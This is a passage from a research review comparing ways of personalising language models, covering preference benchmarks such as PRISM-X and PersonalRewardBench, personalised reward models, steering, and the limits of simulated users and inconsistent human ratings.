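Akbulut and colleagues also discuss a 2025 experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues used prompts, fine-tuning and reward models to tailor political arguments to people's demographics or initial views. Personalisation had a small effect on persuasion compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. The result is only indirect evidence about preferences, because people can enjoy a reply without being persuaded by it. But it suggests that fine-tuning does not automatically make personal information more useful.

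### How the results fit with PRISM-X

| Study | Who judged | What the system knew | Compared with | Main result | Contrast tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kirk and colleagues (PRISM-X)** | 530 people, for themselves | Past choices, or a description | Base model and pooled fine-tuning | Personalised fine-tuning slightly ahead of pooled; prompting last | Weights against context, and individual against pooled data |
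| **Zhang and colleagues** | 3 annotators, for other people | Attributes from past conversations | The same models without attributes | 54.6% of replies no better than generic | Prompting against no personalisation |
| **Shenfeld and colleagues (PReF)** | 28 volunteers, for themselves | 15 choices | Standard GPT-4o replies | 67% win rate | Personalised selection against a generic model |
| **Singh and colleagues (FSPO)** | 50 people, for themselves | A few choices | Base model, and a model trained to imitate replies | 68% and 72% win rates | Training plus individual information against neither, and against imitation alone |
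| **Balepur and colleagues** | 10 students, for personas they wrote | A persona | A DPO model with the same persona | Better tailoring | Whether training helps a model use a description |
| **Akbulut and colleagues** | 992 people, for themselves | A survey persona or past conversations | The same model with neither | Repeated use mattered more for perceived usefulness | Prompting against no personalisation |
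| **Four-week British trial** | Adults, for themselves | Past conversations | A model without them | No gain in engagement or helpfulness | Prompting against no personalisation |

Only PRISM-X had people compare personalised fine-tuning with pooled fine-tuning on the same preferences, so the other studies can't confirm or contradict its finding that individual data added little to pooled data. PReF and FSPO reported higher win rates than the 59% for personalised fine-tuning in PRISM-X, but they used different opponents and questions, so the higher rates don't show that they used individual information better.

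PReF's results conflict with the PRISM-X result on prompting if that result is taken to apply to prompting in general. PReF left GPT-4o's weights unchanged, and its prompts for personalised replies named just two traits, such as "concise" and "confident". These replies still beat the standard ones, whereas prompting in PRISM-X lost to the base model. PReF had learned about its users from choices they had made minutes earlier, and it selected the best of many drafts. The PRISM-X prompts described the person, and the model had to infer what kind of reply would suit them. The PRISM-X result is therefore better evidence against those particular prompts than against leaving a model's weights unchanged.

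Like PRISM-X, the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues found that adding facts about a user to a prompt often achieves little, even with newer models. The annotators' slight preference for personalised replies conflicts only mildly with PRISM-X, because shorter replies could explain nearly all of prompting's disadvantage in the opening turn there.

Balepur and colleagues studied a different question, but their pilot suggests that prompting may work better with a model trained to use profiles. PRISM-X did not test this, because it gave its profiles to ordinary Llama models.

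## Predicting choices that people have already made

Asking people to judge new replies is slow and expensive, so researchers more often test personalisation on recorded choices. They hide some of a person's choices, give a system the rest, and count how often it correctly predicts which of two replies the person chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test uses real preferences, and researchers can easily try many methods on the same people. However, it only measures how well a system judges existing replies. A system that does this well may still be unable to write a reply that suits the person.

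Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to compare how well SynthesizeMe and other methods predict choices that users have already made. After filtering, it includes 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, half of whom are test users. Each user's conversations are sorted by date. A method can learn from the first 50% of a test user's conversations and check what it has learned on the next 20%, then must predict the choices in the last 30%. The median PRISM user has 22 preference pairs, so a method learns from about 11 and predicts about seven. The median Chatbot Arena user has only about two pairs to predict, so those results are much less precise.

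The benchmark leaves out most ordinary choices. It removes requests with little room for taste and pairs on which all five automated judges agreed. Among users with at least five pairs, these two filters cut PRISM from 52,580 pairs to 16,705 and Chatbot Arena from 10,092 to 1,338. The second filter was used because when every judge agrees, one reply is probably just better. But it also removes the choices that are easiest for a generic judge to predict, so such a judge is bound to score poorly on the rest. The filter also keeps arbitrary choices, because judges disagree about those too.

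### Pooled training against descriptions of the user

Ryan and colleagues published their results in 2025. These are the scores on PRISM for methods using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Information about the user | Training on people's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Generic judge** | None | None | 52.8% |
| **Judge with demographics** | Age, gender and similar facts | None | 54.1% |
| **Judge with running memory** | Observations from past conversations | None | 54.2% |
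| **Judge with best SynthesizeMe prompt** | Persona and example choices | Only to refine the persona-writing instructions | 55.2% |
| **VPL** | Past choices, as a vector | Filtered data | 58.2% |
| **Pooled reward model** | None | Larger, unfiltered data | 64.3% |
| **Pooled reward model plus persona** | Persona | Larger, unfiltered data | 63.1% |

The 95% margins of error are about 1.2 points for the four judges and 1.7 points for the other methods. Information about the user helped the judge slightly, and it didn't help more capable judges much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, rose from 56.5% to 57.8% with a SynthesizeMe prompt. The pooled reward model had no information about individuals, yet it beat VPL by six points and the best prompt by nine.

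The pooled model also had a larger training set of 43,532 PRISM pairs, which were all the available pairs except the ones it had to predict. The personalised methods used the filtered benchmark, which has 16,705 pairs including the hidden ones. The pooled model's training data also included the test users' earlier choices, although they weren't labelled by user. Its lead over VPL therefore reflects more data as well as a different method. Part of this advantage would carry over to a real service, because a pooled model can learn from people who visit once and leave too little history for personalisation.

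The last two rows of the table make a fairer comparison because both models learned from the same pairs. Personas were available for about 60% of those pairs. Adding them lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with the 8B model and raised it by 0.5 points with a 70B model. Both changes are within the margin of error, so written personas had no measurable effect once a model had learned from the population.

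The personas may have been too generic to help. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether each persona strongly matched the statement about AI behaviour that a PRISM participant had written. Personas written by the 8B model matched the right participant 50% of the time and a random participant 46–47% of the time, so they carried little information about individual taste. Personas written by the 70B model matched the right participant 56% of the time.

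SynthesizeMe helped more on Chatbot Arena, where it raised the 8B judge's accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6%. With a 70B judge, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice a user supplied. Accuracy did not rise steadily on PRISM, and Ryan and colleagues suggest this may be because each participant's pairs are clustered in a few conversations. The pooled 8B model was still more accurate than SynthesizeMe's 8B judge on Chatbot Arena, at 68.3%. Ryan and colleagues recommend training a pooled model first when there is enough data, then adding personalisation.

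### A personalised model that beat the pooled one

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) reported a personalised reward model that did better than the pooled one. The model writes out an assessment before it gives a score. It uses the person's past choices and any stated preferences to describe what they probably want in the current situation, then turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each reply against them. The description can change with the request, since the same person might want brevity while driving and a more expressive style in casual conversation.

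Training has three stages:

- The model learns to imitate assessments written by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, after a filter has removed the poor ones.
- Reinforcement learning rewards the model when it gives the chosen reply the higher score. It also earns up to half as much again when another model finds that its assessment covers the user's known preferences.
- In the last stage, the share of difficult pairs gradually increases, and only correct predictions earn a reward.

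With Llama 3.1 8B, P-GenRM predicted 65.3% of PRISM choices, compared with 63.3% for a pooled reward model retrained for the comparison. The standard errors are about 0.6 points each, so the gap is about 2.5 times its standard error. P-GenRM also led on Chatbot Arena, by 72.7% to 67.2%, though with more uncertainty. These results suggest that individual information can add to pooled data. But unlike the pooled model, P-GenRM also reasoned before scoring and was trained on text written by a much stronger model. Measuring how much of the two-point lead came from individual information would require a version of P-GenRM trained in the same way but without user histories.

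The study is more informative about weights and context. An untrained 8B model reached 58.3% when instructed to describe the user, set criteria and score the replies. Training raised that to 65.3%, with the user's history still in the prompt. Most of the gain therefore came from the model learning, from many people's choices, how to use one person's history. The same kind of prompt took o3, a stronger model, from 56.3% to 63.9% without training, about level with the pooled 8B model. This supports the suspicion that prompting did badly in PRISM-X partly because ordinary Llama models are poor at using profiles.

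The kind of information also mattered. On a 15% sample of PRISM, o3 predicted 62.4% of choices with no information about the participant, 63.3% with demographics and 64.2% with the participant's statement about AI behaviour. It reached 66.2% with that statement, an inferred persona and the participant's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity mattered. People's own accounts of what they wanted helped more than their demographics, but even the full set of information added only 3.8 percentage points.

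#### Extra computation and similar users

P-GenRM can also write several assessments of a reply and average their scores. Zhang and colleagues grouped users into 50 clusters with similar inferred preferences, so that the model could also score the reply using the profiles of other people in the user's cluster. The final score is the sum of the user's average and the similar users' average. With 16 assessments for the user and eight similar users, accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1%.

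Most of this gain came from repeating the assessment. Writing 32 assessments from the user's own history, with no similar users, gave 67.7% accuracy, which is the same within the margin of error. Raising the number of similar users from eight to 16 lowered accuracy to 64.6%.

P-GenRM scored 57.7% with eight similar users' profiles and without the user's own, compared with 65.8% with eight assessments from the user's own history. This is good evidence that it responds to the individual, since a model that ignored the profile would have scored the same either way. But the eight-point gap doesn't measure the gain from having the right profile over having none, because P-GenRM had learned to rely on the profile in its prompt, and somebody else's could make its predictions worse. Indeed, 57.7% is well below the pooled model's score.

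### A small test of steering

A developer can also personalise a model without training it or adding to its prompt. In the bachelor's thesis *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, Diaconescu (2026) tested steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity as it processes each token. The vector for the whole population was the average difference in Llama 3.1 8B's activity between the preferred and rejected replies in 200 PRISM pairs. The personalised versions combined four vectors, for toxicity, attacks on identity, profanity and threats, with different weights for each user. One version based the weights on how toxic the replies the user rated low were, and the other learned them from choices with a Bradley–Terry model.

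Diaconescu counted how often steering made the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The population vector did so for 54.3% of 197 pairs, the toxicity-based weights for 59.9% and the learned weights for 55.3%. The standard error is about 3.6 points, so the individual versions' lead could easily be due to chance. The 59.9% was also the best result from several steering strengths, which inflates it compared with a single planned test. The learned weights beat the population vector by only one point, even though they came from the complete history of choices, which appears to include the test pairs. These percentages aren't comparable with the accuracies on PersonalRewardBench, because steering can make the preferred reply more likely while the model still favours the rejected one.

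### Pairs written to differ in personal fit

A recorded choice between two replies may have little to do with personal taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty by creating pairs of answers that differed mainly in how well they met one user's criteria. The benchmark's design differs from that of the similarly named PersonalRewardBench. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that this user would want covered. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. A reward model is correct when it rates the first higher. The users never chose between the answers, so the benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a person's criteria, not whether it can predict their choices.

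Without any information about the user, the best score was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development. With the user's list of criteria in its prompt, the same model scored 98–99% across the three subject areas. This high score is less impressive because the same model had written the answers from the same lists. It still suggests that current models can apply a person's criteria almost perfectly when given them, and that inferring those criteria is the harder task.

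The 75.9% also reflects the overlap between individual wishes and what most people want. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to their supervisor, which many people would expect from a good answer. The answers also differed slightly in general quality. Human annotators rated the helpfulness of those that followed the list at about 4.9 out of 5 on average, and the others at between 4.3 and 4.6.

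Ma and colleagues also gave reward models each user's past questions. This raw history made general-purpose reward models less accurate. When a separately trained model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to at least its original level and often exceeded it. P-GenRM also writes criteria before it scores, so both studies suggest that models use a person's history better when it is first turned into specific criteria.

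Ma and colleagues also tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better replies. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and separately to train a small chat model. The model that was least accurate on their benchmark came second in both tasks. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for picking replies and 0.37 for training. Neither was statistically significant, which would require a correlation of about 0.89 with only six models. For PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. However, another language model scored the replies against the users' lists, so the comparison favoured the benchmark built from those lists. A few points of accuracy are therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the resulting replies.

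### Whose choices are hard to predict

Average accuracy can hide large differences between people. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 datasets. Participants had rated short texts for qualities such as politeness, humour or hatefulness, so the study concerns judgements of text in general, not of chat replies. For each person, the researchers calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently.

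People who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 2.5% of the squared rating range. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings a person had supplied was not significantly related to accuracy.

This seems to contradict the earlier calculation, in which more data from a person improves the estimate, but Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people rather than removing ratings from the same person. Their algorithms also use data from other users, so someone with few ratings gets predictions close to the average, which work well if that person is typical. The 0.8-point rise per choice on Chatbot Arena is more direct evidence that extra data helps, though the group of users there also changed as the required number of choices increased.

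The result on disagreement is more troubling, because these algorithms were worst at predicting people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation. However, people may also disagree with others because they answer carelessly. No algorithm can predict careless answers, and the study could not distinguish them from unusual taste.

P-GenRM's results are more encouraging, because it predicted the choices of people in small clusters about as accurately as those of people in large ones. Its average accuracy on PRISM was 65.3% overall and 65.2% when every cluster of users counted equally. But the clusters group people by the preferences the model inferred for them, so someone whose preferences it inferred wrongly could still have been placed in a large cluster.

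### How far people agree with themselves

No system can predict every choice, because people are not fully consistent. In PRISM-X, participants rated their conversations with the four models out of 100 and also ranked the models in the same session. Kirk and colleagues found that the model with the highest rating also came first in the ranking 68.8% of the time. Guessing at random would give 25%, so this figure isn't comparable with accuracies on pairs, where chance is 50%.

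Another of their measures, Kendall's tau, allows a rough comparison. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between participants' ratings and rankings averaged 0.57, so about 79% of pairs were in the same order if ties are ignored. A system that reproduced a participant's ratings exactly would therefore get about one in five of their pairwise rankings wrong. P-GenRM's 65% and the pooled model's 63% are both about halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and this 79%.

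Self-consistency isn't a strict limit, because both the ratings and the rankings contain mistakes. Suppose each measure reflects the participant's real preference with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 79% gives a q of about 88%, so a system that had learned the real preference could predict the rankings better than the participant's own ratings do. But the errors were probably not independent. Participants gave both answers within minutes and could remember the first one, which makes them look more consistent than they would be on different days. The comparison also mixes two tasks, because PRISM-X participants judged whole conversations, while PersonalRewardBench consists of single replies that automated judges found hard to separate. People may well be less consistent about those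 replies, which would lower the limit.

Consistency also depends on what counts as a choice. Participants' ratings and the prices they said they would pay agreed on the best model 72% of the time. Their explicit judgements agreed with their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. A system that learned to predict which model people talk to most would often favour a different model from the one they say they prefer.

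### Do all annotations express a preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations don't express a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, or misunderstand what they are rating. Ghafouri and colleagues say developers should find out which annotations reflect stable preferences before deciding whether to pool or personalise them.

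Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which the same participant rated nearly identical prompts and replies more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 cases, or 19.9%. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

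These examples don't show how common non-attitudes are. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the ratings conflicted, so the 57% they classed as non-attitudes is a share of inconsistent answers and amounts to under 4% of all 683 repeats. They also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their repeats. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20% unless many participants had only one or two repeats, which would make individual rates very unstable. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by asking whether the content gives any basis for a preference, so conflicting ratings of a greeting count as non-attitudes by definition.

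Unstable ratings also don't necessarily mean unstable choices. PRISM participants rated replies side by side, so the same greeting may score 100 next to three poor replies and 50 next to three good ones. Preference pairs use only the order of replies within a turn. The participant who rated the answer about Kanye 87 and then 54 might have preferred it to the same alternative both times. Researchers would have to show people the same pair twice to find out, because repeated ratings of single replies are only a rough substitute.

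The amount of inconsistency in PRISM is too small to explain most prediction errors. If a fraction f of choices were coin tosses, a system that predicted all the others perfectly would have an accuracy of 1 − f/2. That would be 90% if f were 20%, and f would have to be 70% to limit accuracy to 65%. Much of the remaining error must come from real preferences that the systems have failed to learn, or from choices that are uncertain but not completely random.

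Ghafouri and colleagues have better evidence that inconsistency can distort averages. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the errors lean in one direction and won't cancel out in a large sample. Simple carelessness could also shift the averages this way, because random answers would pull the average down if attentive people rate most of the prompts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the general charge of inattention by noting that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

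Arbitrary choices harm personalised methods more than pooled ones. Random errors largely cancel across thousands of users, but a personal estimate may depend on about 20 choices. If one choice in five were random, each choice would carry only 64% as much information. In the earlier example of a taste for warmth, a user's own data would then overtake the population average after about 31 comparisons instead of 20. The median PRISM user has only 22.

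## Tests with simulated users

To have new replies judged without recruiting people, researchers have mostly used simulated users. These cost little and can judge any number of replies, but someone has to decide what they prefer.

### Where simulated preferences come from

One way to simulate a user is to give a language model a persona and have it choose as that person would. P-SOUPS, a dataset from 2023, does this with six personas. Li and colleagues, who used it to test P-DPO, list the instructions that GPT-4 followed when it compared pairs of replies. One persona wants replies that an elementary school student could understand, and its opposite wants replies that only a PhD student in the field could. Another pair wants either concise or very informative replies, and the last wants either friendly and witty replies or unfriendly ones. Because the personas are paired opposites, they disagree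 about nearly everything. They also overrepresent rare tastes, since few real users want a chatbot to be rude to them.

Simulated users can also be too consistent. In another test, Li and colleagues took ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts for the TL;DR dataset and replaced their choices, so that seven always picked the longer summary and three always picked the shorter. After training on these choices, P-DPO gave the three an empty summary. Li and colleagues had worked out beforehand that this was the ideal result, because someone who always picks the shorter text would score an empty one highest. A real person who likes brevity would object well before the summary became empty.

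In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built simulated users from ten existing reward models instead of personas. As in PReF, a user's score for a reply is a weighted sum, in this case of the ten models' scores.

Zollo and colleagues give each simulated user a random set of reward-model weights that add up to 1. Eight strong language models answered 10,402 open-ended prompts, and every reward model scored every answer. Simulating another user then requires only a new set of weights.

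A setting called α controls how evenly the weights are spread. At 0.05, the value used in most of the experiments, the weights are on average as concentrated as if about 1.4 reward models shared them equally. A population of 1,000 users therefore consists largely of variations on ten types, and a method that can recognise a user's type has most of the information it needs to predict that user's choices. The users are also perfectly consistent, because the same weights and replies always produce the same winner.

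A majority of PersonalLLM's simulated users preferred the same one of eight replies on only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave a reward model 500 personas from a public collection, a majority agreed on close to 90% of prompts. An ordinary description of a person may barely change which reply a model scores highest, so personas can produce too little disagreement. They can also produce too much, as in P-SOUPS, where opposite instructions force the preferences to conflict.

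Models given demographic personas can also exaggerate differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions as people with given demographics. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The models reproduced the overall distribution of answers fairly well, especially when asked for probabilities, but none predicted individuals better than a table of each demographic group's most common answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated group differences at least as much as a Llama model with 8 billion weights.

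*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that simulated respondents vary much less than real people, which looks like the opposite problem. The two findings are compatible, since a model can exaggerate the differences between groups while making the members of each group too alike. Both studies concern survey answers, but the same distortion in a simulated user would inflate the scores of any personalisation method based on demographics, because the method and the simulated user evaluating it would rely on the same stereotypes.

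A higher score from a simulated user may also have nothing to do with personal taste. Zollo and colleagues added past replies, labelled as ones the user had liked, to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the simulated users scored its new replies higher. However, scores also rose when the replies labelled as liked were really the ones the user had liked least. All the examples came from stronger models, so the Llama model probably benefited from seeing better writing.

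### One comparison on three datasets

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and TL;DR. Only TL;DR contains choices by real people, and the researchers kept the five annotators who had made the most choices. For PersonalLLM, they used eight reward models as users. Each method had to predict which of two replies a user preferred, and most were built on Llama 2 7B, from 2023. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets.

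| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing reward model, no further training** | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| **Pooled reward model** | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| **Shared reward model with user ID as text** | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| **Separate per-user model** | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| **Shared reward model with user embeddings** | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| **VPL** | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| **GPO** | 51% | 81% | 59% |
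| **Similar past choices in the prompt** | 48% | 51% | 49% |

The user embeddings are the ones from P-DPO, applied to a reward model. Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small extra network to predict a person's choices from a few examples. The best personalised method beat the pooled model by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. On TL;DR, the existing reward model, which was not trained on the annotators' choices, beat every method except user embeddings.

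The ranking of methods depends heavily on the data. On P-SOUPS, user embeddings and separate models were far ahead, while the pooled model performed at chance because its training data contained opposite answers. On TL;DR, all the methods except prompting performed about equally well. Prompting was no better than chance on any dataset, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the small model's difficulty in learning from examples. That result is out of date, as OpenAI's o3 has since used PRISM participants' histories to predict their choices about as well as a pooled reward model.

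The amount of data was also unrealistic. The largest P-SOUPS training set had 50,000 choices by six users, or more than 8,000 each, while the median user in the filtered PRISM data had 22 pairs. With 1,000 training choices, separate models reached 74% on P-SOUPS and user embeddings only 55%. Learning from other users normally helps when data is scarce, but here much of what a model learned from one persona was wrong for its opposite.

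#### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues explain these differences with a measure they call "room for personalization". Its lower bound is the accuracy of a pooled model and its upper bound is how consistent each user is. The gap between them is the most that individual information could add:

room = consistency of individual users − accuracy of the pooled model

P-SOUPS users are perfectly consistent by construction, so the room for improvement is 100 − 49, or 51 points. On PersonalLLM it is 26 points. Nobody measured how consistent the TL;DR annotators were, but Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to exceed 90%. That would leave room for improvement of up to 26 points on TL;DR too, although the best method gained only 4.

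The measure overstates the room for personalisation on TL;DR because it attributes every error by the pooled model to individual taste. Some of those errors concern preferences that the annotators shared but the model failed to learn. A majority vote better indicates what perfect pooled training could achieve, and it matched each TL;DR annotator's choices 81% to 87% of the time. With consistency at 90%, that leaves 3 to 9 points for personalisation to gain. This range is approximate because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.

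Comparing each user's choices with the majority vote also shows which users pooling serves badly. The PersonalLLM user who differed most from the other seven agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, which is worse than chance, compared with 58% to 86% for the others. A separate model for this user reached 71%. User embeddings, which share data across users, beat separate models for six of the other seven users but reached only 57% for this one.

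In the same breakdown, VPL's accuracy equals the pooled model's for all eight users. This would happen if VPL's encoder had collapsed and ignored the user. GPO predicted the unusual user best, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two of the others. These differences are weak evidence about human minorities, because the unusual user is a reward model that happens to score replies differently from the other seven.

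GPO did best with new users. After 30 choices from a new PersonalLLM user, it reached 83%, close to the 85% of a model trained on that user's full data. Thirty choices reveal much more about a user when tastes are perfectly consistent and there are few types of user to tell apart.

#### Losses on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also found that training reward models on personal preferences reduced their performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". Before this training, their reward model scored 92% for safety and 84% for reasoning on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score.

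| Training data | Separate models: safety | Separate models: reasoning | Pooled model: safety | Pooled model: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P-SOUPS** | 82% | 77% | 70% | 58% |
| **PersonalLLM** | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| **TL;DR** | 93% | 84% | 87% | 83% |

On all three datasets, the pooled model scored lower than the separate models on both safety and reasoning. On P-SOUPS, its safety score fell by 22 points, compared with 10 for the separate models. The name "personalization tax" is misleading, because the non-personalised model lost more. The losses more likely come from further training on narrow or contradictory preferences, which overwrites some of what the reward model had learned. P-SOUPS users contradict one another completely, so pooled training on their choices changes the weights without teaching the model anything useful.

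The test also covered only reward models, so it doesn't show that a chat model trained with them would give more dangerous answers. Newer models may lose less than Llama 2 7B did. Anyone who fine-tunes on preferences should still repeat the safety tests afterwards, whether or not the training data identifies users.

### P-DPO's original results

Personalised fine-tuning looked promising in Li and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of P-DPO, before real users tried it. GPT-4 made the training choices in P-SOUPS by following six instructions and judged the results by following them again, so the test measured how well P-DPO had recovered GPT-4's reading of each instruction. P-DPO had a win rate of 91% against a model with pooled fine-tuning. It also beat the starting model 70% of the time when that model had the persona's exact instruction in its prompt and P-DPO did not. At least by GPT-4's reading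 of the instructions, this seems to favour changing weights over adding context.

Li and colleagues then tested P-DPO on PRISM, where the training choices came from people. GPT-4o judged the replies, and three versions of P-DPO had win rates of 62% to 66% against ordinary DPO. When PRISM participants returned for PRISM-X and ranked the models themselves, personalised fine-tuning beat pooled fine-tuning only 51% of the time, though the two evaluations differ in several ways.

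| | P-DPO evaluation (2024) | PRISM-X |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | GPT-4o, given each user's profile, feedback and other choices | The users themselves |
| **Pooled model's prompt** | Included the user's demographics and stated preferences | No information about the user |
| **What was compared** | Single replies to prompts from 2023 | New conversations two years later |
| **Users** | 20, of whom 10 had no embedding of their own | 530, all with their own embedding |
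| **Ties** | Counted as a win for both sides | Participants ranked the models |

The win rates come from only 76 comparisons, so the best and worst versions of P-DPO differ by three replies. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 points either way. A version without any written information about the user won 51% of comparisons for the same 20 users and 65% in a larger check with 70 users. The larger check covered 256 conversation turns and is better evidence that GPT-4o favoured P-DPO.

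Ties may also have inflated the win rates. If GPT-4o called a tie in one comparison out of ten, counting each tie as half a win instead of a full win would lower a reported 65% to 60%. Li and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred.

Ten of the 20 users had contributed nothing to the training data, so P-DPO used its generic embedding for them and had no more information about them as individuals than the pooled model did. If P-DPO also won more than half of these users' comparisons, something other than personalisation must have helped. The published win rates combine both groups of users, so they don't show whether this happened.

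The pooled model may also have been a weak baseline. Its prompt included the user's description, and in PRISM-X, Llama models given such descriptions did worse than those without them. The pooled model in the 2024 test won only 42% of comparisons with replies that participants had chosen in 2023.

The judge, GPT-4o, may also have biased the results, since language models elsewhere rated personalised replies higher than human annotators did. It could see the user's stated preferences and may have given higher scores to replies that visibly matched them. The PRISM-X simulation gives some indication of how much this mattered.

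### GPT-4o in place of the participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated PRISM-X with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their statement about AI behaviour and their description of their values. In one condition, GPT-4o ranked the participant's four real conversations. In the other, it received the same instruction as the participant, such as to discuss something controversial, then held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. The comparison covered 1,855 trials from 497 people.

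| | GPT-4o ranks the participant's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with people's overall scores for the models** | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| **Identified the participant's favourite** | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| **Put a pair of models in the same order** | 61% | 56% |
| **Ranked a model best when it was listed first** | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| **Ranked a model best when it was listed last** | 15.0% | 7.2% |

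The simulated users reproduced the overall result well, with both fine-tuned models ahead of the base model and prompting last. When GPT-4o judged the participants' conversations, it placed pooled fine-tuning slightly above personalised fine-tuning, the reverse of the human ranking. A correlation of 0.99 is compatible with this because people scored those two models almost equally. A high correlation is also easier to reach with only four models. Like people, GPT-4o preferred longer, more specific and more sycophantic replies, which would be enough to produce roughly the right order without accounting for individual tastes.

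The scores also suggest that using a model as the judge can't by itself explain P-DPO's earlier lead. The simulated scores differed from the human ones by about 0.01 on average, on a scale where the four models' scores add up to 1. Even if all of that difference favoured personalised fine-tuning, its win rate against pooled fine-tuning would be about 54%. GPT-4o's judgements might have differed in the 2024 test because it had more information about each user, including feedback on the conversation. But the weak opponent, the treatment of ties and the small sample probably contributed more to P-DPO's lead.

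The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. Random guessing would identify a participant's favourite model 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings did so 68.8% of the time. A rule that ignores the participant and always predicts the population's ranking is a more demanding baseline. Based on the published scores, it would identify the favourite about 32% of the time and order about 59% of pairs correctly. GPT-4o's own conversations gave no better results than this rule. Its judgements of the participants' conversations were better, but only by about eight percentage points for favourites and two for pairs. The rule has an advantage because it is based on the human results. Even so, a detailed profile of each person gave GPT-4o little information about which model that person would prefer.

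Position bias accounts for some of the errors. GPT-4o was instructed to ignore the order of the models when ranking them, yet in its own conversations it favoured the first model over the last by more than six to one. People slightly favoured the last position, at 28.6%. Because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, the bias mostly cancels in the overall scores but adds noise to every individual prediction. Averaging rankings over several orders would remove some of that noise, so GPT-4o could probably have done better than these figures show.

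#### Conversations that people would not have had

When GPT-4o chose the topics, it tended to pick familiar policy debates, such as remote work and universal basic income. Participants also brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and recent news that GPT-4o's training data didn't cover. Messages from different simulated users were far more alike than messages from different people, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

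Simulated users also wrote differently from people. On scales from 1 to 10, an automated grader gave people's messages 7.3 for naturalness and GPT-4o's 2.3. Simulated users scored 3.4 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for people, and often repeated details of their profile word for word. The same four chat models gave simulated users replies that were 0.4 points more sycophantic, 0.9 more specific and 1.3 more opinionated than their replies to people. A test with simulated users can therefore misjudge a chat model even if the final verdict is sound, because the model's replies differ from those people would get.

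Sycophancy from participants also led the models to reply slightly more sycophantically, while sycophancy from simulated users led them to reply less sycophantically. A developer using this simulation to check whether flattery builds up during a conversation would have concluded that models correct for it.

### What newer simulators improve

GPT-4o with a written profile is a basic simulator, and Kirk and colleagues don't present it as the best available. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar faults in customer-service tasks, where only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers were also more polite and volunteered more information, which made the tasks too easy. UserLM, which was trained on the user's side of real chats rather than only prompted, also gave nearly twice as many details per message,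 such as ID numbers, as people did.

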